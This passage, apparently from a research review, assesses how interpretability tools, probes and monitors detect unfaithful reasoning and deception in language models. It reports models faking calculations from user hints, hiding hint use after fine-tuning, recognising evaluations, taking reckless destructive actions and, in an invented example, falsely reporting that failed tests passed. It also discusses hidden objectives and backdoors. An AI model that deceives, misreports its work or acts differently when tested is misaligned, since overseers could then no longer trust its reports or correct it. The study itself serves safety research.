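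Unfaithful reasoning, stating known falsehoods, and deception can each occur without the others. If a model recalls an answer and then writes out a textbook derivation, its reasoning is unfaithful even if every line is true. A model that writes a liar's dialogue for a story states known falsehoods without trying to fool the reader. A model could also deceive someone using only true statements, by leaving out the fact that matters. Circuit tracing seems best suited to detecting unfaithful reasoning, because in that case the auditor wants to know which computation led to the answer.

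### Working an answer out and looking it up

Suppose a model answers a question from a published maths test with a five-line solution. It may have used those lines to reach the answer, or it may have memorized the answer and written lines that lead to it. A faithful trace of the model's computation would distinguish the two. Features for intermediate results should feed into the answer if the model worked it out, whereas the path from question to answer should be almost direct if the model recalled it.

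Depth collapse erases this difference by making an answer the model worked out look memorized. An auditor who trusted the trace would then wrongly judge a faithful chain of thought to be unfaithful, while one who knew about depth collapse might dismiss a real lookup as an artifact.

The Dallas example already has this problem. Claude 3.5 Haiku's graph has a path from Dallas to Austin through Texas, but it also has direct positive edges from Dallas features to Austin features. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* treats these edges as a real shortcut that Haiku uses alongside the two-step route. Swapping Texas for California confirmed the two-step route, but it didn't show whether the shortcut exists in Haiku or only in the CLT. To find out how much Haiku relied on each route, an auditor would have to compare their strengths, and depth collapse distorts that comparison.

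Collapse does less harm when the auditor only wants to know which part of the prompt determined the answer. If a model copied its answer from a hint, a collapsed trace would still connect the hint to the answer.

### Three calculations in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The *Biology* paper compares three chains of thought. In one, Haiku needs the square root of 0.64. According to the graph, it gets its answer by computing the square root of 64, so the written reasoning is faithful. In the other two, it needs the cosine of 23,423, which it can't compute directly.

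When the prompt has no hint, Haiku claims to use a calculator, which it doesn't have. The graph shows no sign of a real calculation, so the researchers think Haiku was guessing.

In the remaining case, the user says they worked the problem out by hand and got 4. Haiku is going to multiply the cosine by 5, so the cosine has to be 0.8 to get 4. In the graph, features for the 4 in the hint and for the multiplication by 5 combine to produce 0.8. Haiku worked backwards from the user's answer and presented the result as a calculation. The true cosine is about 0.755 (with the angle in radians), so a rough check might miss the error.

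Lindsey and colleagues tested this explanation by suppressing each group of features in the circuit, which weakened the features downstream. Suppressing the features for 4, for 5 or for division by 5 also moved Haiku's response away from 0.8. When they varied the number in the user's hint, Haiku's reasoning on the cosine problem consistently ended at that number, while its reasoning on the square root problem always ended at the correct answer, despite some second-guessing.

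Varying the hint gives the most convincing evidence, and it doesn't require a replacement model. It shows that the hint determines the answer to the cosine problem. The graph and the suppression experiments show that Haiku divided by 5 to reach that answer, which varying the hint can't show.

The guessing case is much weaker, because it relies on a calculation not appearing in the graph, and the graph misses part of Haiku's computation. Lindsey and colleagues concede that Haiku might have used statistical knowledge, such as that cosines of random numbers tend to be close to 1 or −1. The graph isn't needed to show that Haiku's claim about the calculator was false.

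The researchers also had a clear guess about what they would find. They warn that if their methods found no problem in a model, this would justify only "a very modest update" against the hypothesis that the model is dangerous.

Researchers have used hints to measure unfaithfulness on a larger scale, without looking inside the models. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites an evaluation in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged 25% of the hints that influenced its answers, and DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 39%. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) uses a strict version of the test that counts only cases where the model was wrong without the hint, right with it, and never mentioned it.

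These tests count a chain of thought as unfaithful if it doesn't mention the hint. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) disputes this. On one set of 2,376 questions, Gemma 3 4B changed its answer to match the hint 2,282 times and mentioned the hint in only 10 of those cases. By the usual definition, nearly all the remaining chains of thought are unfaithful. But a model that leaves out one influence on its answer may still have used the steps it wrote down. Researchers would have to change those steps or trace their effects to find out.

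### Classifying graphs of reasoning steps

Reading graphs one at a time is slow, so Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026) tried to automate it in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, using a method they call circuit-based reasoning verification (CRV). They trained a per-layer transcoder for every MLP in Llama 3.1 8B, with 131,072 features per layer, of which at most 128 can be active at once. The model then solved Boolean expressions, arithmetic expressions and school maths problems from the GSM8K dataset.

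For each written step, the researchers computed an attribution graph at the step's last token and kept the parts that most influenced the output. They reduced the graph to numbers describing properties such as how many features were active, how strong and influential they were, which layers they were in and how densely they were connected. They then trained a classifier made of many small decision trees to predict from these numbers whether the step was correct.

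They scored the classifier by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong step gets a higher score than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect classifier gives 1. The baselines used the model's output probabilities or its raw activations:

| Task | Steps that are wrong | Best baseline | CRV trained on this task | CRV trained on another task (best result) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
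| Boolean | 0.2% | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Arithmetic | 1.2% | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| GSM8K | 6.6% | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.57 |

CRV beat every baseline when it was trained on the task in question, but a high AUROC can still mean many false alarms when errors are rare. To catch 95% of the wrong arithmetic steps, CRV would also flag 37% of the correct ones. Only about

$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.012}{0.95 \times 0.012 + 0.37 \times 0.988} \approx 3\%$$

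of the flagged steps would be wrong. The researchers don't propose CRV as a practical tool, partly because it needs so much computation.

The classifiers transferred poorly between tasks. One trained on GSM8K did worse than guessing on Boolean expressions. Training on all three tasks together brought the arithmetic score back to 0.91 and the GSM8K score to 0.71, so one classifier can learn several kinds of error if it sees examples of each. This does little to help an auditor looking for a kind of deception with no examples to train on.

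The labels also mark mistakes, not unfaithfulness. A model can follow its written steps and still get a sum wrong. An unfaithful chain of thought can also contain correct steps, such as multiplying 0.8 by 5 to get 4 in Haiku's cosine problem.

### Good predictions from an unfaithful graph

A classifier like CRV can work even if its graphs are not mechanistically faithful. Researchers compute an attribution graph from the network's activations on a prompt and from weights that stay the same for every prompt. If $H$ stands for the activations, $G$ for the graph, $\phi(G)$ for the list of numbers taken from it and $Y$ for whether the step is correct, then

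$$I(Y;\phi(G)) \le I(Y;H)$$

where $I$ measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. A good score on new data therefore proves that the activations contain information about errors and that the graph preserves some of it. It doesn't prove that the network took the paths in the graph. In the XOR example, someone could predict the network's answer perfectly from the CLT's active features, although the CLT had skipped the second step.

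Even a transcoder's failures can improve CRV's predictions, because CRV measures, among other things, how much influence comes from error nodes. If Llama makes more mistakes in unusual internal states, and the transcoders reconstruct those states badly, then poor reconstruction will help predict mistakes.

Zhao and colleagues removed groups of measurements to see which ones mattered. Removing those that describe how the graph is connected lowered the arithmetic AUROC only from 0.92 to 0.91, while removing those for the strength and influence of individual nodes lowered it to 0.88. So the classifier seems to depend fairly little on the graph's overall shape, though the influence scores do depend on the graph's edges.

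Graphs computed just before the model wrote a step still gave an AUROC of 0.86 on arithmetic, so part of the signal may reflect the difficulty of the problem rather than a mistake in progress. Problem length doesn't explain the whole result, though, because CRV kept its advantage among problems with the same number of operations.

The researchers also used CRV to correct two errors, which is better evidence about what caused them. Asked to evaluate (7 × ((5 + 9) + 7)), the model computed 5 + 9 = 14 and then wrongly multiplied 14 by 7. The graph for this step contained a very active last-layer feature associated with multiplication. When the researchers set this feature to zero, the model added 7 first and reached the correct answer, 147. They corrected the other error by strengthening a feature that was too weak.

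Encouragingly, switching the multiplication feature off was enough to produce the correction, without the large negative values that many other experiments need. But a feature in the last layer can affect the output directly, so suppressing it may stop the model from multiplying regardless of why it chose to. According to the paper, all analysis after the transcoders were installed used the modified model, so the correction is weaker evidence about the original Llama than the "Sacramento" result is about Haiku. As evidence that the transcoders were good, the researchers cite training losses that levelled off. This shows that training had converged, but not how closely the transcoders matched the original.

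### Secrets and hidden hints

*Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (Lim, Leow and Chia, 2026) looked for deception itself. The researchers gave Qwen3-4B 100 prompts containing a secret, such as a random string of letters and digits, and an instruction to keep it hidden. A user then asked for the secret. They counted any response that didn't reveal it as deceptive.

They traced paths from words like "hidden" and "private" through attribution graphs built with per-layer transcoders. They kept the 112 features that flipped a response when strengthened or weakened. For the main test, they took the ten that appeared in the most prompts and added or subtracted five times each feature's activation, so an activation of 1 became 6 or −4.

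Weakening the ten features made the model reveal every secret it had withheld. Strengthening them made it withhold 21% of the secrets it had previously revealed, but also reveal half of those it had withheld. The researchers count these as false positives. If the features simply produced secrecy, strengthening them shouldn't have made the model reveal so many withheld secrets, so the intervention may also have disrupted the model in other ways.

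The ten most common features did significantly better than control groups of ten features drawn at random from the other 102. But every control feature had already flipped a response during the search. The comparison therefore shows that the most common features have stronger effects than the rest of the list, but it does not rule out that unrelated features would also have an effect at this strength.

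Two features in the circuit, one for secrets and one for obscuring information, had far more connections than the other eight. Weakening these two revealed all the withheld secrets, compared with an average of 45.8% for pairs of the other eight. This supports the circuit, because the researchers chose the two for their connections. The reported p < 0.001 is harder to accept. With only 28 control pairs, a comparison of ranks can't give a p-value below 1/29, or about 0.03, so the reported value presumably depends on an assumption about the shape of the distribution.

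The larger problem is that this behaviour is not deception in any of the three senses. A model that openly declines to reveal a password hasn't stated a falsehood or tried to create a false belief. The features may simply represent the instruction to keep the secret, in which case weakening them has much the same effect as deleting that instruction from the prompt.

In *Believe it or Not* (ICML 2026), Singhal and Kumar first used reinforcement learning to train Gemma 3 1B to exploit answer hints in multiple-choice questions and conceal this by inventing plausible reasoning. The model answered 98% of the questions correctly with hints and 38% without, but never mentioned a hint.

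Singhal and Kumar then applied CLTs trained on the original Gemma model to the fine-tuned one. As with any dictionary trained before fine-tuning, computation added by fine-tuning should end up mostly in the reconstruction error, so they detected anomalies by looking for places where the CLTs failed. Most of the new computation was in layers 20 to 23. Two CLT features were also active on every tested prompt in the fine-tuned model but never in the original.

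The method located changes without retraining the CLTs, but it couldn't identify what had changed. Training had also altered harmless things such as response format, and the part of the change specific to hints was about a tenth of the total. Features active on every prompt might just as easily reflect the new format as the concealment.

Singhal and Kumar interpret another result as proof of a general hiding mechanism. The pattern of new reconstruction errors was nearly the same whether the hint was right or wrong, with a correlation of 0.971. But suppose the change consists of a part common to all prompts and a hint-specific part that varies one-tenth as much. Even if the hint-specific parts were completely unrelated in the two conditions, the correlation would be

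$$\frac{10^2}{10^2+1^2} \approx 0.99$$

The high correlation may only mean that the common part is large. A better control would be a second model trained on the same response format without hints to exploit. The difference between 98% and 38% remains the clearest evidence that the model uses the hints, and measuring it only requires removing the hints from the prompts.

### Linear probes

A linear probe is a simpler detector that doesn't need a replacement model. It gives an activation $h$ the score $w \cdot h + b$, with weights fitted to labelled examples. It has no circuit that could be unfaithful, but it doesn't show how the network arrived at its answer.

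In 2025, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained deception probes on pairs of examples in which a model made the same factual statement after being told to pretend to be honest in one and deceptive in the other. The probes achieved AUROCs above 0.96 on much more complex scenarios, such as concealing insider trading and deliberately underperforming on tests.

In later tests, the method detected deception unreliably. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) applied it to Gemma 2 9B on ten deception datasets in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*. The average AUROC was 0.689. On one dataset, where the model contradicts facts it knows when put under pressure, the AUROC was 0.374, so the probe tended to rate honest responses as more deceptive than dishonest ones.

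The wording of the training instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance across 2,000 probes. With the best wording for each dataset, average performance rose to 0.797, but the researchers chose those wordings after seeing the results. The best single probe chosen in advance reached 0.721.

By contrast, probes trained and tested on parts of the same dataset scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. So the activations nearly always contained something that distinguished the two kinds of response. But directions that worked on one dataset often failed on another, and some may have picked up quirks of that dataset instead of deception.

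Training deception probes on more varied examples can make them more reliable. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, found that probes with AUROCs above 0.96 on clean tests became unreliable when conditions changed. Adding varied writing styles to the training data raised their average AUROC to between 0.979 and 0.983 on styles absent from that data. This is a substantial improvement, though a new style is a smaller change than a new kind of deception.

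A probe for known falsehoods can fail more completely. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) tested truth probes on models that answered falsely, including one that had learned to do so through rewards. Probes trained only on contexts where the model complied had AUROCs near zero at the final layer. Probes trained on a mixture of compliant and deceptive contexts reached 1.000.

An AUROC near zero means that the probe got almost every comparison backwards, which takes as much information as getting them right. This probably happens because the probe was trained while the model complied, when the true answer and the answer the model was about to give were the same. A probe could learn either one and get the same training score. When the model lies, the two answers differ, and a probe that learned the answer the model is about to give marks the lies as truths.

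A replacement model judged only by output agreement has the same weakness, since two different explanations fit all the training examples. The remedy is also similar, because the two explanations lead to different predictions in the mixed contexts. But to create that mixture, someone must already know which answers are lies.

### Evaluation awareness

If a model classifies a conversation as a test, it may behave well only for that reason, or it may treat a dishonest answer as part of an exercise. Deception researchers therefore want to know whether a model recognizes tests, even when its output doesn't mention them.

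The English descriptions from natural language autoencoders can suggest that a model is aware of being evaluated even when its text never mentions an evaluation, which is an advantage over reading the chain of thought. But Šekrst and Geld's objection still applies, since the activations may only represent artificial wording.

Steering the model with an edited description leaves the same ambiguity. In one experiment, Anthropic's researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in a description of which numbers a task rewards. They converted the difference into a steering vector, which changed the model's choices. They treat this as evidence that the original description had revealed a belief. Šekrst and Geld reply that the vector may act like a new instruction in the prompt. The experiment shows that the activations influence the choices, but the activations might represent a belief, the task's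 rules or just a tendency to give certain outputs.

Smith and colleagues found that models can often tell artificial prompts from real ones when asked. They asked several Google models whether system prompts from MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to lie, looked like ones they would encounter in deployment. Larger, newer models generally judged most of the scenarios unconvincing, and all but one model rated most types of MASK prompt far less plausible than prompts from real users. When asked who would write such prompts, Gemini 2.5 Pro often guessed an AI safety researcher. The question may have prompted this suspicion, so the answers don't show that Gemini was considering tests before it was asked.

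A representation that seems to track whether the model is being tested might only track artificial wording. The two are hard to separate because a model would probably use such wording as a clue that it was being tested. Researchers could compare realistic prompts that mention a benchmark in passing with clumsy, artificial-sounding prompts from real users. If the representation were strongly active only on the clumsy prompts, it would be tracking their style. If it were strongly active only on the realistic ones, that would be stronger evidence that it tracks being tested, though it might still be tracking the mention of a benchmark.

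### Labelling real deception

To measure how well any detector works, researchers need examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Smith and colleagues think the lack of such examples is the main obstacle to progress.

Strategic deception differs from a conditioned response that has the same effect. A poker player bluffs because of what an opponent will believe, whereas a dog that whines by the door to get into the garden may have learned only that whining opens doors. A model trained to give wrong answers to users named Alice is probably more like the dog. The same is probably true of a model that learned to summarize loan applications from certain nationalities more critically, even though it also fooled a monitor that penalized any mention of nationality. A detector could be right not to flag either model and still lose points on a benchmark that counts both as deceptive.

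Role-play can also make it hard to tell whether a model is lying. In one MASK prompt, the model is a secret service agent who must tell the president whether there has been a security breach. Gemini assured the president that everything was secure, and described its own posture and steady gaze as a novelist would. Under MASK's rules, this counts as a lie, but Gemini may have been writing fiction.

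A prompt can also change what the model represents as true. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, it kept claiming to be Qwen under most questioning. In the MASK scenarios, by contrast, it nearly always gave its real identity once they told it to stop role-playing. They conclude that the Qwen prompt may have changed Gemini's belief about itself, in which case its answer was wrong but not deceptive.

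Labelling errors can put the wrong detector in first place. Suppose a share $q$ of the examples labelled deceptive are really role-play, and a perfect detector of strategic deception can't tell them from honest responses. Its measured AUROC would be

$$(1-q)\cdot 1 + q \cdot \tfrac{1}{2} = 1 - \tfrac{q}{2}$$

If half the examples were mislabelled, it would score 0.75. A detector that reacted to any false statement, including fiction, could score 1. But this kind of mislabelling can't fully explain the probe's score of 0.374, because the formula never gives less than 0.5.

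Labeling deception from the chain of thought avoids some of this ambiguity, because a written plan to deceive leaves little doubt. But any deception the model doesn't write down gets labeled honest. A detector that only recognized written plans would therefore look perfect, and researchers would have no labeled examples of unwritten deception to show that it fails.

Smith and colleagues suggest changing what the model believes about its situation and observing whether its behaviour changes. If it gives a false report only when it has reason to think the reader can't check, the report is less likely to be just a conditioned response. Such experiments take a lot of work for each behaviour. They also require establishing what the model believes, and a model maintaining a lie may also answer questions about its beliefs dishonestly.

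## How the faithfulness required depends on the claim

An auditor who can't show that a model was deceiving someone may still be able to show something narrower. Take an invented case. A coding assistant tells its user that all the tests passed, although two failed. The auditor traces the reply and finds an active feature labelled "being graded". The audit report could now make any of these claims:

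- The model had an internal state that tracks being graded.
- That state caused it to misreport the tests.
- The same mechanism will make it misreport tests on other tasks.
- The model has no other harmful mechanism.

The three views of replacement models nearly agree on what it takes to show that the state exists, and part over the broader claims.

### Claims that a state exists

A local replacement model matches the original network's activations exactly on its prompt, so an active feature measures something about the original network, much as a high score on a linear probe does. That measurement would still be correct even if the transcoder's output to later layers were entirely wrong.

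The label may be wrong, though. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* gives the example of a state that is active whenever a prompt mentions Dallas, Houston or El Paso. The state might stand for Texas, for those three cities, or for large cities in the southern United States. An auditor could test these possibilities with prompts that mention a small Texan town and then Atlanta. For the coding assistant, the equivalent test would use prompts that discuss grading when nobody is grading the model, and graded tasks that never mention grading.

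People who consider close agreement sufficient would also want a low reconstruction error at that token. The strict view adds little because the claim includes no causal steps. A pragmatist would skip these checks and test on the fresh prompts.

Anthropic made a claim of this kind in its system card for Claude Mythos 5, the document that reports its tests of the model. Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goal. According to the card, interpretability analyses "indicate that it is aware that these actions are transgressive". If so, ignorance doesn't explain the behaviour, but the awareness may not have influenced what the model did.

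### Claims about a cause

Šekrst and Geld illustrate the gap with a state that is active on words like "sorry" and is described as "the model deciding to soften bad news". The words identify the state, but "deciding to soften bad news" is a claim about what the state does, which only an intervention can test.

For the coding assistant, the auditor would suppress the "being graded" feature in the original network, with attention free to change, and check whether the assistant then reports the two failures. If it does, and suppressing comparable features has no such effect, the "being graded" state contributed to the false report, which is enough for a pragmatist. People who rely on agreement would accept the path in the graph if error nodes had little influence on it, but that is hard to defend when the experiment on a single prompt takes so little effort.

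The strict view requires more evidence only when the auditor makes a stronger claim. Suppose the auditor claims that the assistant inferred from the file names that someone was grading it, and that this inference led to the false report. The suppression experiment doesn't test that inference, so the auditor would have to change the file names, check that the "being graded" state changes, and then restore that state to see whether the false report returns.

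Developers already make causal claims without a replacement model. All Things How, a technology site, describes one from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.7. When researchers suppressed the model's internal representations of evaluation awareness, its deceptive behaviour increased more than it had in earlier models. Anthropic said the finding needed further work and released the model without fully resolving it.

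### Claims about new inputs

An attribution graph covers one prompt, but an auditor can learn something about other prompts from a faithful graph, because the network's weights don't change between prompts. Suppose the "being graded" feature, at its usual strength, adds 3 to the input of a feature that promotes "all tests passed" and has a threshold of 2. If that connection runs straight along the residual stream, the "being graded" feature will add about 3 on any prompt where it is equally active, apart from differences in normalization.

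The feature's other inputs change from task to task. On another task, features for an explicit error message might subtract 2 from the total, leaving 1. The feature would then stay inactive, and the assistant may report the failures honestly. Connections that run through attention heads carry over less well, because the attention pattern is different on every prompt.

One faithful circuit therefore supports the prediction that the effect should follow if these features are active and little else interferes. The auditor can't tell from the circuit how often those conditions hold. Haiku's circuit for refusing bomb requests had the same limitation, since the disguised request kept its early steps from happening in time.

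An auditor can measure the two parts separately. This matters because, as Šekrst and Geld point out, the Dallas graph took a great deal of human effort for a single prompt, while a production model runs billions of times a day. Reading one feature doesn't require a graph. Suppose the auditor runs the suppression experiment on 50 tasks where the feature is active and finds that the feature caused a false report in 40 of them. The auditor then reads the feature on 100,000 logged tasks and finds it active in 2,000. If the 50 tasks were typical, that suggests about 1,600 false reports. This estimate leaves out false reports that arise in other ways.

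Agreement scores have an advantage here, because a sudden drop on new inputs is a sign that the old circuits may not apply. On the strict view, the two models must also respond alike to interventions across the whole range of inputs the claim covers. A pragmatist would repeat the suppression experiment on a sample from that range and wouldn't extend the claim to inputs unlike the sample.

### Claims that nothing is there

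An auditor can prove that a harmful mechanism exists by finding one example, but can't rule one out by finding harmless circuits, however many. Graphs with few errors and no suspicious features describe only the prompts that the auditor traced, though they may satisfy someone who relies on agreement. On the strict view, ruling out a harmful mechanism requires showing that the replacement model would have reproduced it on every input that could trigger it, and nobody has shown this for a language model.

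The track record that pragmatists rely on at least provides a number, though that number can be disappointing, as *AuditBench* showed. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of mechanistic interpretability, and that risk seems greatest when an audit finds nothing wrong.

### What an alarm and a clean result are worth

Some invented numbers show how much harder it is to clear a model than to find a flaw. Suppose 10% of models like the one under audit have a hidden objective. A tool based on a replacement model detects 60% of these and raises a false alarm on 5% of the others. Let $p$ be the prior probability of a hidden objective, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate. Then

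$$P(\text{objective}\mid\text{alarm}) = \frac{pd}{pd+(1-p)f}, \qquad P(\text{objective}\mid\text{clean}) = \frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d)+(1-p)(1-f)}$$

Out of 1,000 models, 100 have a hidden objective, and the tool flags 60 of them. It also flags 45 of the 900 that don't. So 60 of the 105 flagged models, or 57%, have a hidden objective. Among the 895 models the tool doesn't flag, 40, or about 4.5%, have a hidden objective that it missed.

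Now suppose a less faithful replacement model lacks many of the relevant features, and detection falls to 20%. The table also includes a follow-up test that is ten times likelier to succeed if the objective is real:

| Probability of a hidden objective | Tool detects 60% | Tool detects 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Before the audit | 10% | 10% |
| After an alarm | 57% | 31% |
| After an alarm and a successful follow-up | 93% | 82% |
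| After a clean result | 4.5% | 8.6% |

The follow-up multiplies the odds by ten, which makes up for most of the difference between the two tools. After a clean result, the follow-up can't help because there is no suspected objective to test, and the worse tool's clean result barely changes the probability.

A second search could strengthen a clean result. If an equally good tool with unrelated blind spots also found nothing, the probability would fall to about 1.9% for the pair that detects 60%, but only to 7.3% for the pair that detects 20%.

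False alarms do much less damage than misses. If the better tool raised them on 20% of harmless models instead of 5%, an alarm would be right only 25% of the time, but a successful follow-up would still raise that to 77%. The chance that a clean result is wrong would rise from 4.5% to 5.3%. So a replacement model that invents circuits mainly wastes the auditor's time, but omitted circuits make clean results less reliable.

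All of this assumes that the follow-up is independent of whatever caused the alarm, which may not be true. Suppose the "being graded" feature responds to artificial wording. If the follow-up steers the model along the same feature, the model may change its behaviour whether or not it has a hidden objective. Say the test succeeds for 80% of real objectives and 8% of ordinary false alarms, but half of the false alarms have a cause that makes the test succeed as often as a real objective would. The test then succeeds on 44% of false alarms, and a success raises the probability that the better tool's alarm is real to only 71%, instead of 93%. A behavioural follow-up avoids the shared feature but can fail if the model recognizes the test and behaves well.

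### What developers claim from internal evidence

Developers increasingly present their evidence as a safety case, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Such an argument usually has to include a claim that some kind of harm is absent or very unlikely. A replacement model would have to be most faithful when used to support this kind of claim.

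None of the headline arguments in the developers' recent documents rests on one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low and refers to an earlier report for the reasons. That report, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from August, argues that unknown misalignment that is both severe and pervasive is "very unlikely". It gives four grounds:

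- experience with Anthropic's earlier models
- experience with training processes designed adversarially
- the particular training that the models received
- the alignment assessment of the finished models

Taken separately, these grounds support only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", so the stronger conclusion depends on combining them. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the prior is 10% and each ground halves the odds. If the four are independent, the probability falls to about 0.7%. If they all repeat the same evidence, it falls only to 5.3%. The report notes that several of the grounds could weaken together if evaluation awareness is more prevalent than Anthropic believes.

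Much of the evidence about the finished model is behavioural. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the model got the best score so far on an automated behavioural audit using thousands of simulated scenarios, which Anthropic calls its most comprehensive alignment test. Anthropic adds that its alignment testing still has limits. METR (2026), an independent evaluator of AI models, also tested Opus 5.5 before release, but assessed its effect on AI research, not its alignment.

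Anthropic's change of risk rating over the summer was also based on behaviour. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 noted that an earlier model, Fable 5, had been rated a very low alignment risk, and that Opus 5 had no new concerning alignment properties. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 rated the risk as low instead of very low, because of incidents during cybersecurity evaluations. The July argument relied on comparison with Fable 5, so it would also miss anything that model's assessment had missed. The internal evidence about awareness in Mythos 5 and Opus 4.7 concerned particular states and their effects, and neither finding requires a replacement model.

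OpenAI is at an earlier stage. In September 2026, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement-learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star". The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists the proposed measures, which include secure sandboxes, live monitoring, and limits on how often models may recognize tests before training stops. OpenAI also wants to keep automated graders from seeing the chain of thought, so that training doesn't teach models to evade monitors that read it. None of the listed measures involves a replacement model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says the company has now introduced safety cases. It relies heavily on monitors that read the model's reasoning and actions.

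OpenAI uses internal evidence to raise alarms. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), classifiers read the activations at every token a monitored model generates. They pass possible problems to automated investigators, which examine the model's tool use, its available reasoning and the sequence of events. If an alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. The whole system adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of the activity it monitors. The follow-up is fairly independent of the classifiers, since records of a model's tool use can reveal that a classifier misread the activations.

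Pausing on an unexplained alarm is reasonable if the pause causes little disruption. Šekrst and Geld argue that the standard of proof should rise with the damage that acting on a wrong explanation would do, and that an explanation should pass an intervention check before it enters the record of an audit. If a pause prevents the harm, it is worthwhile when the probability of a hidden objective times the harm exceeds the disruption. If the harm would be 15 times as great as the disruption, a pause is worthwhile at any probability above 6.7%. With the invented probabilities, an alarm from either tool justifies a pause, so the better replacement model doesn't change the decision. It does change the decision after a clean result, because it lowers the probability of a hidden objective from 8.6% to 4.5%, which is below the threshold.

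### A safety case built on features

A safety case could in principle rely more on interpretability. According to *Safety Cases*, an online overview, progress in interpretability could eventually let developers understand a finished model well enough to certify that it produces only safe outputs.

Anthropic has published a more modest sketch, one of three hypothetical arguments for deploying a model that might be capable of catastrophic sabotage. All its evidence is imaginary, and the post says that none of the three arguments fully succeeds. In the sketch, developers train sparse autoencoders or something similar on every layer and look for features related to deception, secret agendas and malign plans. If a feature of high concern becomes active while someone is using the model, the session ends. If this happens more than a handful of times, the developers withdraw the model.

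The sketch relies on tests of the alarm, and explicitly doesn't claim that the features describe the model's computation correctly. The developers apply their method to three model organisms, and find that features of concern are active whenever those models misbehave and inactive in harmless situations. Switching the features off prevents the harmful behaviour. A red team also tries to build a misaligned model that gets past the whole procedure. The developers never use the features in training, because a model might otherwise learn to misbehave without activating them.

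Three successes out of three provide limited evidence, because they are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a detection rate as low as 37%. At that rate, with the invented prior of 10% and false-alarm rate of 5%, a clean result would leave a 6.9% chance of a hidden objective. Reducing that chance to 1% would require a detection rate of about 91%, which would take 34 consecutive detections in model organisms to establish. Reducing it to 0.1% would take about 350. Even then, these estimates would apply only if the real flaw resembled the planted ones, and Anthropic lists the realism of model organisms among the sketch's limitations.

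The sketch also proposes a way to address missing features. Developers would measure how many training examples it takes to plant a backdoor (a harmful behaviour that appears only in a specific context) and how many examples of a concept a dictionary needs to learn a feature for it. If a backdoor took 500 examples and a feature took 100, the dictionary would have to be trained on at least a fifth of the model's training text, and somewhat more to allow for chance. The proposal assumes that accidental misalignment needs more examples than a deliberate backdoor. Anthropic concedes that the required number of examples or features might be impractical.

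A harder problem is that a feature for "intent to carry out a harmful plan" will probably also be active when the model writes about Voldemort. Whether the feature is dangerous may depend on the circuit it belongs to, and Anthropic says that some of the sketch's methods may then have to work with circuits instead of features. If those circuits came from a replacement model, the safety case would depend on that model being faithful. An alarm based on the circuits would work only if the replacement model distinguished the villain's plans from the model's own wherever the original network does.

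## Whether replacement models can be made more faithful

Nobody has shown that a replacement model for a real language model meets that condition, and larger transcoders don't seem to come any closer. The largest CLT for Anthropic's 18-layer model predicted the effects of interventions slightly less accurately than smaller ones did. Similarly, Lindsey, Chen and colleagues found in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms* that ordinary transcoders for the same model seemed to respond less like the original MLPs as they grew. This isn't very surprising, because their training doesn't require transcoders to respond to changes as the MLPs do.

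### Jacobian matching

Olah proposed adding this requirement to the training objective. A layer's Jacobian, $J$, is a matrix whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the rate at which output $i$ changes when input $j$ changes slightly. Jacobian matching adds the penalty

$$\|J_{\text{MLP}} - J_{\text{TC}}\|_F^2$$

which is the sum of the squared differences between the entries of the two matrices.

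Networks with the same mechanism can have different weights, so comparing the weights directly wouldn't work. For example, doubling a ReLU neuron's input weights and bias and halving its output weights leaves its contribution to the output unchanged. Such differences don't affect the Jacobian. For a layer of ReLU neurons, the Jacobian is a sum with one term for each active neuron, the outer product of that neuron's output and input weights.

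The penalty detects the memorizing feature in the earlier example from Olah's toy model. On the repeated input, the original network's Jacobian for the first three numbers has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The memorizing feature mixes the three inputs, so its Jacobian has ones in all nine entries. The outputs are identical, but the Jacobians differ in six entries, so the penalty is 6.

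Computing full Jacobians would be far too expensive for a real model. An MLP with 2,560 inputs and 2,560 outputs has a Jacobian with about 6.5 million entries, and a different one for every token. Olah instead compares how the two layers respond to a change in one random direction $v$, using

$$\mathbb{E}_v\, K\,\|J_{\text{MLP}}v - J_{\text{TC}}v\|^2$$

where $K$ is a constant that depends on how long the random vectors are. If each entry of $v$ is 1 or −1 with equal chance, $K$ is 1. In the example, two of the eight possible vectors then give a mismatch of 12 and the other six give 4. The average is 6, the same as the full penalty.

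With this penalty, the toy transcoder no longer learned the memorizing feature, but its features for the three numbers were still slightly off from the correct directions.

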